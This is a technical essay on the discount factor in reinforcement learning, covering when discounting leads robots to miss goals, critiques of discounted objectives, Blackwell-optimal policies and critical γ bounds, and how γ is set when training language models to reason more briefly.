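At γ = 0.95, staying costs 20 and walking costs 13.1, so the robot goes to the goal. At γ = 0.9, staying costs 10 and walking costs 11.4, so the optimal policy is to push against the left end of the row forever. The two costs are equal when 5γ⁴ = 1 + γ + γ² + γ³, or γ ≈ 0.916. Below that value, a robot that starts at state 0 never reaches the goal, although the goal is five steps away and nothing blocks the path. At γ = 0.9, a robot that starts at state 1 also turns back, while one that starts at state 2 continues to the goal.

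The failure depends on the costs. If every step cost 1, walking to the goal would have a lower total cost than staying for every γ above 0, because the robot would incur the same cost per step for fewer steps. Here the steps cost more near the goal, and discounting gives an endless series of small costs a lower total than a few large ones. Georgiev and colleagues prove that whenever a robot can either reach a goal or enter a cycle that avoids it, there are some costs and some discount factor for which the optimal discounted policy misses the goal. They acknowledge that a careful choice of γ could avoid the problem, but they consider discounting an unreliable heuristic and prefer to minimize the real cost in time, energy or money.

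That is easy in this example because the task ends at the goal and the undiscounted cost of getting there is finite. For a robot that has to repeat the trip forever, Georgiev and colleagues consider average cost per step, which also needs care. If returning to the start takes one free step, each round trip costs 15 over six steps, or 2.5 per step, while staying at 0 costs 1 per step. The robot will therefore make the trip only if the designer adds a bonus of more than 9 for each arrival.

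## Is discounted reinforcement learning a well-posed optimization problem?

An optimization problem consists of a set of candidates and a rule that scores each one. Naik and colleagues argue that in continuing tasks, an agent that can't express every possible policy usually has no best discounted policy, whatever γ is. This objection is more basic than the problem in the earlier examples, which assumed that discounted reinforcement learning supplies both the candidates and the rule. Each γ then had a best policy, and the danger was choosing the wrong γ.

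### The argument

1. By the usual definition, given earlier, an optimal policy is one that no other policy beats in any state.
2. This definition only partly orders policies. One policy may have a higher value in some states and a lower value in others, and then neither ranks above the other.
3. An agent that stores a separate action for every state in a table has no problem with this. Bellman and Dreyfus proved in 1959 that some policy has the highest value in every state at once, and a table can hold it. But most practical problems have too many states for a table, so the agent uses a more compact form, such as a neural network of fixed size. That form can express only some policies, called the representable policies, and the policy that is best everywhere is usually not one of them.
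4. For each representable policy, there is usually another that does better in some states and worse in others. The phrase "best representable policy" then has no definite meaning, and the agent has no target.

The third step matters because a table lets the agent change its action in one state without affecting any other. A network uses the same parameters for many states, so improving the agent's behavior in one state can make it worse in another.

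Naik and colleagues limit the argument to continuing tasks. In an episodic task, the sum of rewards over an episode already gives every policy a score.

### Two states and one action

Suppose the world alternates between two states, A and B, whatever the agent does. Action x gives a reward of 1 in A and 0 in B, while action y gives 0 in A and 1.1 in B. The agent can't tell the states apart, so it has to use the same action in both.

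An agent that starts from A and always takes x receives rewards of 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, with a discounted value of 1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1/(1−γ²). If it starts from B, the same rewards come one step later, so the value is γ/(1−γ²). If it always takes y, the value is 1.1γ/(1−γ²) from A and 1.1/(1−γ²) from B.

| Policy | From A, γ = 0.8 | From B, γ = 0.8 | From A, γ = 0.95 | From B, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
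| Always x | 2.78 | 2.22 | 10.26 | 9.74 |
| Always y | 2.44 | 3.06 | 10.72 | 11.28 |
| x at A, y at B (not representable) | 5.22 | 5.28 | 20.97 | 21.03 |

At γ = 0.8, x is better from A and y is better from B, so neither policy dominates the other. Choosing between them at random doesn't produce a dominant policy either. If the agent takes x with probability p at every step, its value is 2.44 + 0.33p from A and 3.06 − 0.83p from B. Increasing p raises the value from A and lowers the value from B, so no choice of p dominates another.

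The conflict disappears when γ is above 1/1.1, or about 0.909. Waiting one step for the larger reward is then worthwhile even from A, so y is better from both states. A restricted set of policies can therefore contain a best policy, but it is not guaranteed to.

Such a conflict can also arise without discounting. Suppose each episode lasts one step and begins at A or B with equal probability. There is nothing to discount, but x is still better at A and y is still better at B. The designer scores each policy by its expected reward per episode, which averages over the starting states. This score is 0.50 for x and 0.55 for y, so the conflict causes no difficulty. A continuing task also needs some average over states, and the dispute is about which average to use.

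### Turning many values into one score

A designer can give each state s a weight μ(s) and score a policy by the sum of μ(s) · V(s), where V(s) is the discounted value of s under that policy. For any fixed set of weights, this score ranks all policies, including the restricted ones.

One choice is to weight each state by the probability that the agent starts there. In the example with γ = 0.8, x scores higher if the agent starts at A with probability above 5/7, and y scores higher if the probability is lower.

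This objective is well defined, but Naik and colleagues reject it as unsuitable for an endless task. They argue that it gives too much weight to the agent's early steps, since the agent may never return to its starting states and may spend most of its time in very different ones. If the agent in the example always starts at A, the objective favors x at γ = 0.8 only because x yields its first reward one step earlier. Over a million steps, however, x earns 500,000 and y earns 550,000.

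They also consider fixed weights that don't depend on where the agent starts. They accept that these could be useful in some applications, but someone would have to tell the agent the weights, which they regard as an extension of the usual framework.

The remaining choice is to weight each state by d(s), the share of time that the agent spends there in the long run under the policy. With these weights, γ has no effect on the ranking. Dewanto and Gallagher give the derivation, which starts from the Bellman equation. Let r(s) be the expected reward in state s under the policy, and average both sides of the equation using the weights d(s):

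Σ d(s)V(s) = Σ d(s)r(s) + γ Σ d(s)V(s).

The same sum appears on both sides because one more step doesn't change the long-run shares. If the agent's current state has the distribution d, so does its next state. The first sum on the right is the average reward, so

(1−γ) Σ d(s)V(s) = average reward.

In the example, the agent spends half its time in each state under either policy. At γ = 0.8, the two state values average 2.5 for x and 2.75 for y, and multiplying by 1 − γ = 0.2 gives 0.50 and 0.55. At γ = 0.95, the averages are 10 and 11, and multiplying by 0.05 gives the same results.

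Naik and colleagues point out that the same thing happens with any discount weights that depend only on delay and have a finite sum. Hyperbolic weights don't qualify, because their sum is infinite.

With fixed state weights, γ affects how a discounted objective ranks policies in an endless task, but the weights favor particular states for reasons that may have little to do with the task. Weighting states by how often the agent visits them avoids this problem, but then γ has no effect on the ranking.

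### Why greedy algorithms still depend on γ

Common algorithms such as Q-learning don't maximize the weighted average in the identity, so they don't necessarily maximize average reward. They estimate the discounted value of each action available in the agent's current state and pick the highest. This comparison ignores how a different policy would change how often the agent visits each state, which would change the weights.

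A policy can have a higher discounted value than another in every state and still earn less in the long run, because it keeps the agent in states with lower values. In the earlier two-choice example with γ = 0.8, always going left has a higher discounted value than always going right in all nine states. But an agent that goes left spends its time in states worth between 0.61 and 1.49, with an average of 1, while an agent that goes right spends its time in states worth between 1.22 and 2.98, with an average of 2, because it is often close to collecting the +2. Multiplying these averages by 1−γ gives average rewards of 0.2 and 0.4 per step.

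Naik and colleagues accept that an algorithm could estimate discounted values and then maximize their weighted average directly. In that case γ would be only a tuning parameter. Letting γ approach 1 is another possible remedy, but it has its own difficulties.

### What each objective costs

The main reply to the critique is that start-state objectives are already standard. *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* (Zhang and Ross, 2021) defines the discounted objective as the expected discounted return from the distribution of starting states. This objective assigns each policy a single number, so it can rank any set of policies.

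They still prefer average reward for continuing tasks, but for a different reason: researchers train most agents on a discounted objective, then evaluate them without discounting on the vast majority of benchmarks. Zhang and Ross adapted TRPO, a widely used learning algorithm, to maximize average reward, and report that it did significantly better than the original on the most challenging simulated robot tasks.

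A start-state objective suits an episodic task well, because the agent keeps returning to its starting states. It also suits a process with a real, constant chance of stopping at each step, because the objective then equals the expected total reward. The critics' complaint about the early part of an agent's life is strongest when the process never stops, its owner doesn't prefer sooner rewards, and γ is used only for convenience. Dewanto and Gallagher note that even where a start-state objective fits, the best policy for one set of starting states may not be best for another.

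Average reward has drawbacks too. As in the earlier maze example, it ignores rewards that the agent collects only once. Dewanto and Gallagher suggest using it in episodic tasks by adding a zero-reward step from the end of each episode to the start of the next. An agent that escapes the maze quickly then earns more per step than a slow one.

This changes the objective. Suppose one policy earns 12 in an episode of 20 steps and another earns 10 in an episode of 5 steps. The first earns more per episode, but the second earns more per step (1.67 against 0.57, counting the extra step). Which policy is better depends on whether the agent has a limited number of episodes or a limited amount of time.

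Average reward can also fail to rank policies if it depends on where the agent starts, as in the earlier building with two unconnected rooms. If A and B were such rooms, action x would earn an average of 1 in room A and 0 in room B, while y would earn 0 in room A and 1.1 in room B. Neither policy is better in both rooms, so the designer again needs starting probabilities to choose. Naik and colleagues avoid this case by assuming that long-run behavior doesn't depend on where the agent starts.

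They also state that, with an explicit objective, a best representable policy always exists, but this needs a further condition. In the alternating version of the example, suppose a network can give x any probability p strictly between 0 and 1. The average reward is 0.55 − 0.05p, which approaches 0.55 as p falls but never reaches it. A complete ranking of policies therefore doesn't guarantee a best one, though this makes no practical difference here because the agent can get as close to 0.55 as it likes.

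Finally, average reward lacks the guarantee that errors shrink with every sweep. Tian, Paschalidis and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Gap Between Average and Discounted TD Learning*, explain that no way of measuring the error restores this guarantee, and that the corresponding Bellman equation has more than one solution. (Adding the same constant to every value gives another.)

The new method reduces this disadvantage. It adds the requirement that the values average to zero when weighted by the long-run shares, which leaves a single solution. The amount of data it needs grows with the square of a measure of the problem's difficulty, as in the discounted case, whereas for most earlier methods that also used tables it grew with the fourth power. The result covers only estimating values for a fixed policy, which is easier than finding a good policy.

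### Which version of the claim survives

Discounted reinforcement learning can be ill-posed as an optimization problem in a narrow set of cases. In a continuing task with a fixed γ below 1, there may be no best representable policy if the agent can't represent every policy and the designer compares policies state by state.

Apart from the technical condition about limits, the problem becomes well posed once the designer specifies how to weight the states. If the weights are the same for every policy, the best policy can depend on both γ and the weights. If each state's weight is the long-run share of time the policy spends there, the objective is average reward, and γ does not affect which policy is best.

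Discounted reinforcement learning can optimize the expected discounted return from the starting states, so the broader claim that it has no objective is false. The critics give good reasons to think that this is often the wrong objective for an endless task, but that depends on what the designer wants. Their argument also doesn't affect problems small enough to store each state's value in a table.

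### An update that may not follow any objective

Even when the objective is well defined, an algorithm may not follow it. Policy-gradient methods adjust a policy's parameters step by step, in the direction that raises the objective fastest. This direction is the gradient. For the discounted return from the starting states, the exact gradient is

E[Σ γᵗ · ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) · Q(sₜ, aₜ)],

where the sum runs over steps t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. Here π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s, and Q(s, a) is the discounted value of taking that action and then following the policy. The discount appears twice. It is part of Q, where it reduces the weight of an action's delayed effects, and it is also the outer factor γᵗ, which reduces the influence of decisions that the agent makes later in the episode.

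With γ = 0.99, the outer factor is about 0.00004 at step 1,000, so the agent would learn almost nothing from that step. Most implementations leave the factor out. Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, reviewed all eight policy-gradient algorithms in a popular software library and found that none explicitly applied the outer factor in the policy update. Only one of the eight accompanying papers mentioned the omission.

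Leaving it out can reverse the direction of learning. In the alternating example, choosing x over y gains 1 at A and loses 1.1 at B. Suppose the agent starts at A and γ = 0.8. With the outer factor, the total effect is proportional to

1 − 1.1γ + γ² − 1.1γ³ + … = 0.33,

so the update makes x more likely. Without it, each visit to A and B together contributes 1 − 1.1 = −0.1, so the update makes y more likely. The incorrect update therefore finds the policy with the higher average reward.

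That doesn't happen in general. Dewanto and Gallagher give an exact formula for the gradient of average reward as the sum of two terms. One is the usual update, with states weighted by their long-run shares. The other accounts for how changing the policy changes those shares. In the example, the second term is zero because the agent's actions don't affect which state comes next. In most tasks it isn't zero, but algorithms usually ignore it because it is hard to calculate. Leaving it out is a close approximation when γ is close to 1.

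In episodic tasks, the usual update may not be the gradient of any function. Nota and Thomas prove this with a task of at most two steps. From the first state, the agent moves to a second state with probability p; otherwise the episode ends. In the second state, it receives a reward of 1 with probability q.

Suppose the usual update were the gradient of some score. Each unit increase in p would then raise the score by γq, and each unit increase in q would raise it by p. Now take the policy around a loop:

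1. Raise p from 0.1 to 0.9 while q is 0.1. The score rises by 0.08γ.
2. Raise q from 0.1 to 0.9 while p is 0.9. The score rises by 0.72.
3. Lower p back to 0.1. The score falls by 0.72γ.
4. Lower q back to 0.1. The score falls by 0.08.

The policy has returned to its starting point, but the score has risen by 0.64(1−γ), or 0.064 at γ = 0.9. No such score exists, because a function can't have two different values for the same policy. With the outer factor, a unit increase in q would raise the score by γp instead of p, and the changes around the loop would cancel.

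An update doesn't have to be a gradient to be useful, but Nota and Thomas show that this one can lead to the worst possible policy. In their example, γ = 0, and the agent must use the same probabilities in every state. Its choices have these effects:

| Action | Reward at the first step | Reward at the second step | Later reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | +1 | −2 | +100 | 99 |
| a₂ | −1 | +2 | −100 | −99 |

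Always taking a₁ maximizes both the discounted objective, which counts only the first step, and the undiscounted total. The usual update gives the first two steps equal influence and, because γ = 0 inside Q, ignores the later reward. Taking a₁ instead of a₂ gains 2 at the first step but loses 4 at the second, so the agent learns to take a₂. Nota and Thomas say that similar examples exist for γ of 0.99 or higher if the task is long enough.

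Later work sometimes overstates the result. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) says the usual update is not the gradient of any objective. In their revised version, from October 2026, Nota and Thomas claim only that it need not be the gradient of one. In a one-step episode, for example, the outer factor is 1, so leaving it out changes nothing. Their theorem also doesn't cover updates that reuse old experience or add a reward for randomness, and it doesn't rule out that PPO and TRPO follow the gradient of a temporary objective calculated from a fixed batch of data. Methods without the outer factor often work well in practice, and Nota and Thomas consider the reason an open question.

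### The critics return to discounted methods

*Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024), which shares two authors with the 2019 critique, presents a technique that improves discounted algorithms. The paper takes average reward as the goal and treats γ as a setting of the algorithm. The technique estimates the average reward and subtracts it from every reward before learning.

The technique relies on a result by David Blackwell from 1962. If long-run behavior doesn't depend on the starting state, the discounted value of a state is

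V(s) = (average reward)/(1−γ) + h(s) + an error that vanishes as γ approaches 1.

Here h(s) measures how much more the agent collects in total by starting in s than it would at the average rate. The first term is the same for every state, so it doesn't affect the agent's choice between actions, but it becomes very large when γ is close to 1.

Naik and colleagues illustrate this with a cycle of three states, A, B and C. Moving from A to B gives a reward of 3 and the other moves give 0, so the average reward is 1 per step.

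| γ | Ordinary values of A, B, C | Values after centering |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6.15, 3.93, 4.92 | 1.15, −1.07, −0.08 |
| 0.9 | 11.07, 8.97, 9.96 | 1.07, −1.03, −0.04 |
| 0.99 | 101.01, 98.99, 99.99 | 1.01, −1.01, −0.01 |

At γ = 0.99, the states' ordinary values differ by about 2 percent, so a small relative error in the estimates can hide which state is better. After centering, the differences are as large as the values themselves.

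In tests on a queueing task, an agent decided whether to accept jobs worth 1, 2, 4 or 8 based on how many servers were free. Ordinary Q-learning did worse when γ was very close to 1. With centering, performance kept improving up to γ = 1 over a wide range of settings, and the learned values stayed small. At γ = 0.999, the typical largest value was 0.51 with centering and 1,434 without it. The results at lower γ suggest that the value without centering should have been about 2,700, so ordinary Q-learning may have learned only about half of it by the end of training.

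Adding the same constant to every reward also disrupted ordinary Q-learning, although it doesn't change which policy is best in a continuing task. Centering removed this sensitivity.

Centering makes a high γ easier to use but doesn't remove the problems with a low one. Subtracting a constant c from every reward lowers every policy's value by c/(1−γ), so their ranking stays the same. In the two-choice example, an agent with γ = 0.8 would still go left.

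Reward centering also doesn't carry over to episodic tasks. If an agent receives a reward of −1 per step until it escapes a maze, centering turns every reward into 0, so all policies look equally good.

Centering could let an agent raise γ as its predictions improve without having to relearn most of its values. In the three-state example, moving γ from 0.9 to 0.99 raises every ordinary value by about 90 but changes the centered values by no more than 0.06. Naik and colleagues leave changing γ during training for future work. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) has since tested centering with several algorithms on larger problems, using simulated robots and Atari games.

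### How later work uses the critique

Some papers state without qualification that discounting, as usually implemented, doesn't maximize any objective over a set of policies. One is *Continual Learning In Environments With Polynomial Mixing Times* (Riemer, Raparthy and colleagues, 2021), which also says that discounting makes optimization short-sighted and has no influence on how policies rank. These last two statements can't both be true of the same objective. The ranking is independent of γ only when each policy's state values are weighted by how often the policy visits those states in the long run. The short-sightedness comes from algorithms that act greedily on discounted values.

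Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2026) are more careful in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, which studies agents that must satisfy rules about behavior that continues forever. They write that discounting in continuing tasks is often incompatible with compact representations, and they attribute the stronger claim to those who made it.

They also describe a practical drawback of average reward. Their algorithm needs every state to be reachable from every other, or something close to it. To follow a rule, the agent has to keep track of its progress, and adding this record to the state can make some states unreachable from others. They had to design the record and the rewards to prevent this.

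The critique also appears in economics, where Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, studies whether pricing algorithms learn to keep prices high without being instructed to. Frick cites the critique as showing that maximizing discounted profit with a compact representation is not a well-defined problem, and uses average profit instead. Frick also applies this objection to an earlier analysis based on discounted profit. The objection is too strong as a general statement, because discounted profit from a given starting point is well defined.

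Frick has a better reason for using average profit. If the algorithm sets a price every half hour, γ = 0.99 per step implies a yearly discount factor of about 10⁻⁷⁷, so profit a year away counts for almost nothing. A firm that discounts at 5 percent a year would need a γ of about 0.999997 per step, and a γ this close to 1 causes numerical problems for standard algorithms. Average profit avoids these problems, but it removes the firm's slight preference for earlier profit.

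## How close to one must the discount factor be?

If discounting stands in for long-run reward, γ must be high enough that raising it further wouldn't change the optimal policy. Every finite decision process has such a threshold below 1. The threshold may be low, or so close to 1 that ordinary computer arithmetic rounds it to 1, and calculating it requires knowing a lot about the environment.

### The critical discount factor

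Blackwell proved in 1962 that any process with finitely many states and actions has at least one policy that is optimal for every γ sufficiently close to 1. Such a policy is called Blackwell-optimal. It also has the highest possible average reward, and it takes into account one-time rewards, which do not affect the long-run average.

Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, outline the proof:

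1. For a fixed policy, the Bellman equation gives one linear equation per state. Solving these equations makes each state's value a ratio of two polynomials in γ.
2. The difference between two policies' values in a state is also such a ratio. It is therefore either zero for every γ or zero at only a finite number of points.
3. There are finitely many states and finitely many policies that assign one action to each state. One of these points must be the largest below 1, and above it no two policies change places.

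The critical γ is the lowest value above which every optimal policy is Blackwell-optimal. Grand-Clément and Petrik warn against confusing it with the value from which one particular Blackwell-optimal policy stays optimal. In their example, three actions have the values 1, 6γ − 8γ² and (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ². The first is optimal up to γ = 0.25, the second is better between 0.25 and 0.5, and the first is optimal again from 0.5 on. But the critical γ is 0.75, because the third action ties with the first there, and an algorithm that uses γ = 0.75 could return the third, which is not Blackwell-optimal.

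Even in a process with only two policies, the optimal one can alternate any finite number of times as γ increases toward 1. An engineer who gets the same policy with γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99 therefore can't conclude that it will stay optimal for values closer to 1.

### Slow and unlikely consequences

The critical γ depends heavily on how long actions take to have consequences. If an agent chooses between a reward of 1 now and a reward of R > 1 k steps later, the critical γ is R^(−1/k). The corresponding horizon, 1/(1−γ), is roughly k/ln R when the delay is long, so it grows in proportion to the delay.

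| Later reward | Extra delay | Critical γ | 1/(1−γ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 steps | 0.841 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 100 steps | 0.9931 | 145 |
| 1.01 | 100 steps | 0.99990 | 10,050 |

The last row shows that a near-tie also raises the critical γ. This matters less in practice, because an agent whose γ is too low loses only 1 percent of the reward.

An agent can lose much more by missing an unlikely but lasting gain. In *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026) analyze a process in which an agent can either wait, for a reward of 0, or start an attempt, for a reward of −1. The attempt has three stages, each of which succeeds with probability 1/10, and any failure sends the agent back to the start. After completing all three stages, the agent receives a reward of 1 per step forever.

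Trying is better than waiting when (γ/10)³/(1−γ) is greater than 1, so the critical γ is about 0.999. An agent with γ = 0.99 waits forever and gets no reward, although persistent attempts would eventually bring it a reward of 1 per step. With six stages, the process has only seven states, but the critical γ is about 0.999999. The agent must be willing to accept a negative reward about a million times, on average, before it succeeds.

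### What the bounds require

Grand-Clément and Petrik give a value that is always high enough. Suppose that every probability and reward in the model is a whole number divided by m, that the whole numbers for the rewards are no larger in size than r, and that there are |S| states. Then the critical γ is below 1 − η, where

η = 1 / (2N^(N/2+2) · (L+1)^N), N = 2|S| − 1, L = 2|S| · r · m^(2|S|) · 4^|S|.

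The proof uses the fact that any γ at which two policies tie is a root of a polynomial with integer coefficients. The number 1 is also a root, and any two different roots are separated by at least a minimum distance that depends on the polynomial's degree and the size of its coefficients.

For the three-stage process, which has four states, the formula gives η ≈ 7 × 10⁻⁹². Standard floating-point arithmetic would round 1 − η to 1. The result is still useful in theory because linear programming with exact arithmetic can handle such numbers in a reasonable time. This gives a way to find policies with the best average reward without assuming anything about how the states connect.

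The newer bound of Allamigeon and colleagues is far tighter. For the same process, it guarantees that a discount factor of 0.999975 is enough, while the true threshold is about 0.999. But any general bound must still give values extremely close to 1, because the process with more stages needs them.

The discount factor need not be as close to one when the problem is deterministic and only average reward matters. For the earlier two-choice example, which has nine states and rewards of at most 2, the formula guarantees the best average reward for any γ above about 0.999, although the true threshold is 0.841.

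These bounds help little in an unknown environment, because they require knowing the number of states, the size of the rewards and the precision of the probabilities. Some information of this kind is necessary even in a tiny process. If an agent chooses between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 1 + θ one step later, the critical γ is 1/(1 + θ), which approaches 1 as θ approaches 0.

An agent can't find the critical γ just by estimating the model more accurately. Boone and Tuynman (2025) point out in *Towards Blackwell Optimality* that the critical γ can jump when the model changes very slightly. In a simplified version of their example, one policy earns 3 on the first step and 2 on every later step, while another earns 2 + θ on every step. The second is better when γ is above 1 − θ, so the critical γ approaches 1 as θ shrinks to 0. But if θ is exactly 0, the first policy is better for every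 γ.

No finite amount of noisy data can establish that θ is exactly 0. Boone and Tuynman nevertheless give an algorithm whose chance of recommending a policy that isn't Blackwell-optimal tends to zero as the data grow. They assume that the agent can get from any state to any other. However, a learner can certify its answer in finite time, and so know when to stop, only if exactly one policy satisfies the Bellman optimality equations for average reward.

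### The cost of a high discount factor

Setting γ very close to 1 as a precaution can require much more computation. Policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it, is guaranteed to finish within a number of rounds that grows in proportion to 1/(1−γ), apart from a logarithmic factor. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999999 multiplies 1/(1−γ) by 10,000.

The need for data can grow faster. Allamigeon and colleagues cite methods for learning unknown two-player games that require data in proportion to 1/(1−γ)³, again apart from logarithmic factors. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 would then multiply the data required by about 1,000. For an agent that plans with an estimated model, the number of samples must grow at least as fast as 1/(1−γ)⁴ to keep the error term constant in the earlier bound by Jiang and colleagues. These are worst-case guarantees, and many real problems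 need much less data.

Learning also becomes less stable, because the return is noisier and, without centering, the values become very large. Gradually raising γ until the policy stops changing doesn't avoid the problem. *Issues concerning realizability of Blackwell optimal policies in reinforcement learning* (2019) notes that the values of a Blackwell-optimal policy and its rival become harder to tell apart near the critical γ. An engineer may therefore do better to use a lower discount factor for planning or to maximize average reward directly.

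### What language-model training uses

Language-model training avoids some of these difficulties because it is episodic, which allows γ to be 1. The model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token is a step, and the episode ends when the response does.

The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports that nearly all training frameworks for language models set γ to 1 and that researchers rarely explore other values. *Segmental Advantage Estimation* (2026) calls γ = 1 common practice, and *TPPO* (2026) uses it in its main experiments on reasoning. *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs* (2025) gives the usual reason, which is to avoid penalizing long responses.

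Values of γ that are common in other settings would heavily discount the reward for a long response. If the only reward comes at the end of a 1,000-token response, its weight at the first token is about 0.37 with γ = 0.999 and 0.00004 with γ = 0.99.

One exception is *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), which tests separate discount factors for different parts of the reward, apparently correctness and a penalty. The values range from 0.99 to 1, and a longer run uses 1 for the first part and 0.99 for the second.

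Many of these systems also have a parameter λ, which is easy to confuse with a discount. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025), for example, uses γ = 1 and λ = 0.95. The algorithm credits each token with later changes in the estimated value of the response, and a change l tokens later has weight (γλ)^l. With these settings, a change 100 tokens later has a weight of 0.6 percent. But if the value estimates are accurate, the expected later changes are zero, so λ doesn't affect which responses the training favors, whereas a γ below 1 still would.

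The same paper notes that even with γ set to 1, a common penalty for drifting away from the original model can discourage long reasoning, because it accumulates with each token. The researchers counter this with an extra reward for length.

For an agent that works over many turns, such as a model that repeatedly calls a search engine, a designer could count either a token or a turn as one step. Suppose a task takes 50 turns of 500 tokens each. With γ = 0.99 per turn, a final reward is weighted by 0.61 at the first turn. With γ = 0.99 per token, it is weighted by about 10⁻¹⁰⁹ at the first token. At γ = 1, the choice of step doesn't affect the return. The survey and papers above mostly cover single responses and openly described methods, so they don't show what leading developers use for long agent tasks.

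### Accuracy first, length second

With γ = 1, a correct answer earns the same reward in training whether it takes 200 tokens or 2,000. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) use a γ slightly below 1 to favor shorter answers without losing accuracy.

In their model, a response earns 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Let p be a policy's probability of success, L the average length of its successful responses, and ε = 1 − γ. A correct response of length τ has weight (1−ε)^(τ−1), which is about 1 − ε(τ−1) when ε is small. The discounted objective is therefore

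J = p · [1 − ε(L−1)] + error.

When ε is close enough to 0, the policy with the higher success rate p is better, however small the difference. If two policies have the same p, the second term makes the one with the smaller L better. A Blackwell-optimal policy therefore has the highest success rate available and, among policies with that rate, the shortest successful responses. Failed responses earn 0 at any length, so discounting gives no direct incentive to shorten them.

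The error is at most ½(H−1)(H−2)ε², where H is the maximum length and ε = 1 − γ. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, this bound is about 0.02 at γ = 0.9999. At γ = 0.999 it is about 2, which is too large to be useful because J can't exceed 1.

Ayoub and colleagues illustrate the danger of a lower γ with three policies. Two always succeed, in either three or four steps, but differ in how often they take four. The third always stops after two steps and succeeds with probability p. In the table, p is 0.9, and the first two policies take four steps with probabilities 0.2 and 0.6.

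| Policy | Success rate | Average length | J at γ = 0.9 | J at γ = 0.95 | J at γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable, usually three steps | 100% | 3.2 | 0.794 | **0.893** | **1** |
| Reliable, usually four steps | 100% | 3.6 | 0.761 | 0.875 | **1** |
| Quick guess | 90% | 2 | **0.810** | 0.855 | 0.9 |

At γ = 1 the two reliable policies tie. When γ is between about 0.915 and 1, the shorter of them is best, and below that range the quick guess is best.

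The safe range for γ is much narrower when responses are long. Suppose a model can halve its reasoning from 1,000 tokens to 500. At γ = 0.9999, the objective rewards this change even if accuracy falls from 80 percent to just over 76. At γ = 0.999, it rewards the change even if accuracy falls to 49 percent.

Ayoub and colleagues adapt Grand-Clément and Petrik's bound to this setting, but they can't use it to choose γ because every possible sequence of tokens is a separate state. Instead, they search for the lowest γ that preserves accuracy on the training problems.

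### The experiments

The reward for each response is

γ^K · (correctness reward) + (formatting reward),

where K is the number of tokens in the marked reasoning section. Tokens in the final answer don't count toward K. When the researchers discounted the whole response, accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems called GSM8K fell by 0.5 to 1 percent. The model sometimes left out required formatting or dropped zeros from long numbers.

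Every token in a response shares the same factor γ^K. This agrees with the exact policy gradient described earlier, in which the outer factor and the discount inside Q combine to weight all tokens equally. The discount therefore penalizes total reasoning length without making early tokens matter less than late ones.

The training algorithm, GRPO, compares several responses to the same problem. A further penalty kept the model close to a recent version of itself, because a model that shortens its answers too quickly can lose its ability to reason. The researchers adjusted the number of responses where necessary so that discounted and undiscounted models trained on similar numbers of tokens.

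They trained two smaller models on GSM8K and MATH, a harder set of mathematics problems. They trained two larger models on another mathematics collection and tested the larger models on four separate sets.

| Model | Test | Accuracy, γ = 1 | Accuracy, γ < 1 | Tokens, γ = 1 | Tokens, γ < 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 91.1% | 91.1% | 218 | 170 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 64.8% | 64.6% | 491 | 385 |
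| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 80.9% | 81.1% | 125 | 109 |
| Llama 3 8B | MATH | 24.5% | 24.8% | 328 | 258 |
| Phi-4 | AMC 2023 | 51.0% | 61.0% | 1,134 | 716 |
| Phi-4 | AIME 2025 | 14.0% | 19.3% | 1,264 | 800 |
| Phi-4 | Minerva | 28.5% | 29.9% | 554 | 318 |
| Phi-4 | Olympiad | 36.9% | 35.7% | 1,060 | 708 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AMC 2023 | 50.0% | 59.5% | 737 | 582 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AIME 2025 | 10.0% | 10.7% | 891 | 700 |
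| Qwen2.5 14B | Minerva | 27.2% | 27.4% | 522 | 437 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Olympiad | 35.1% | 34.8% | 798 | 684 |

Responses became shorter in all twelve comparisons, by 13 to 43 percent, and accuracy never fell by more than 1.3 points. This is good evidence that the undiscounted models used tokens they didn't need. But the accuracies agree partly because the researchers reported the γ that gave the shortest responses among those that matched the undiscounted model's training accuracy. In a separate sweep with a smaller model, Qwen3 1.7B, lower values of γ kept shortening responses but could reduce accuracy.

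The gains of about 10 points on AMC 2023 are less certain. That test usually has 40 problems, so 10 points is four problems. The scores are averaged over five evaluation seeds per model, which doesn't show how much they would vary if the researchers repeated the training. Both models also did slightly worse on Olympiad. Ayoub and colleagues suggest that shorter reasoning might generalize better, but leave the question for future work. The models are small by 2026 standards, and longer reasoning would require a γ even closer to 1.

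### What a finite set of policies leaves out

The guarantee that a critical γ exists assumes a finite set of policies. A neural network with continuous weights can represent infinitely many policies, so there may be no critical γ.

Suppose a model can choose any x between 0 and 1, where x measures how much it shortens its reasoning. Its responses have 1,000 − 500x tokens, and its accuracy is 1 − x². At γ = 1, the best choice is x = 0. At every γ below 1, the best x is above 0, because shortening the reasoning slightly raises the discounted reward by more than the lost accuracy lowers it. The best x changes with γ, so no single policy is optimal for all γ close to 1. The best policy loses about 0.06 percentage points of accuracy at γ = 0.9999 and 5.6 points at γ = 0.999, so the loss is negligible when γ is close enough to 1.

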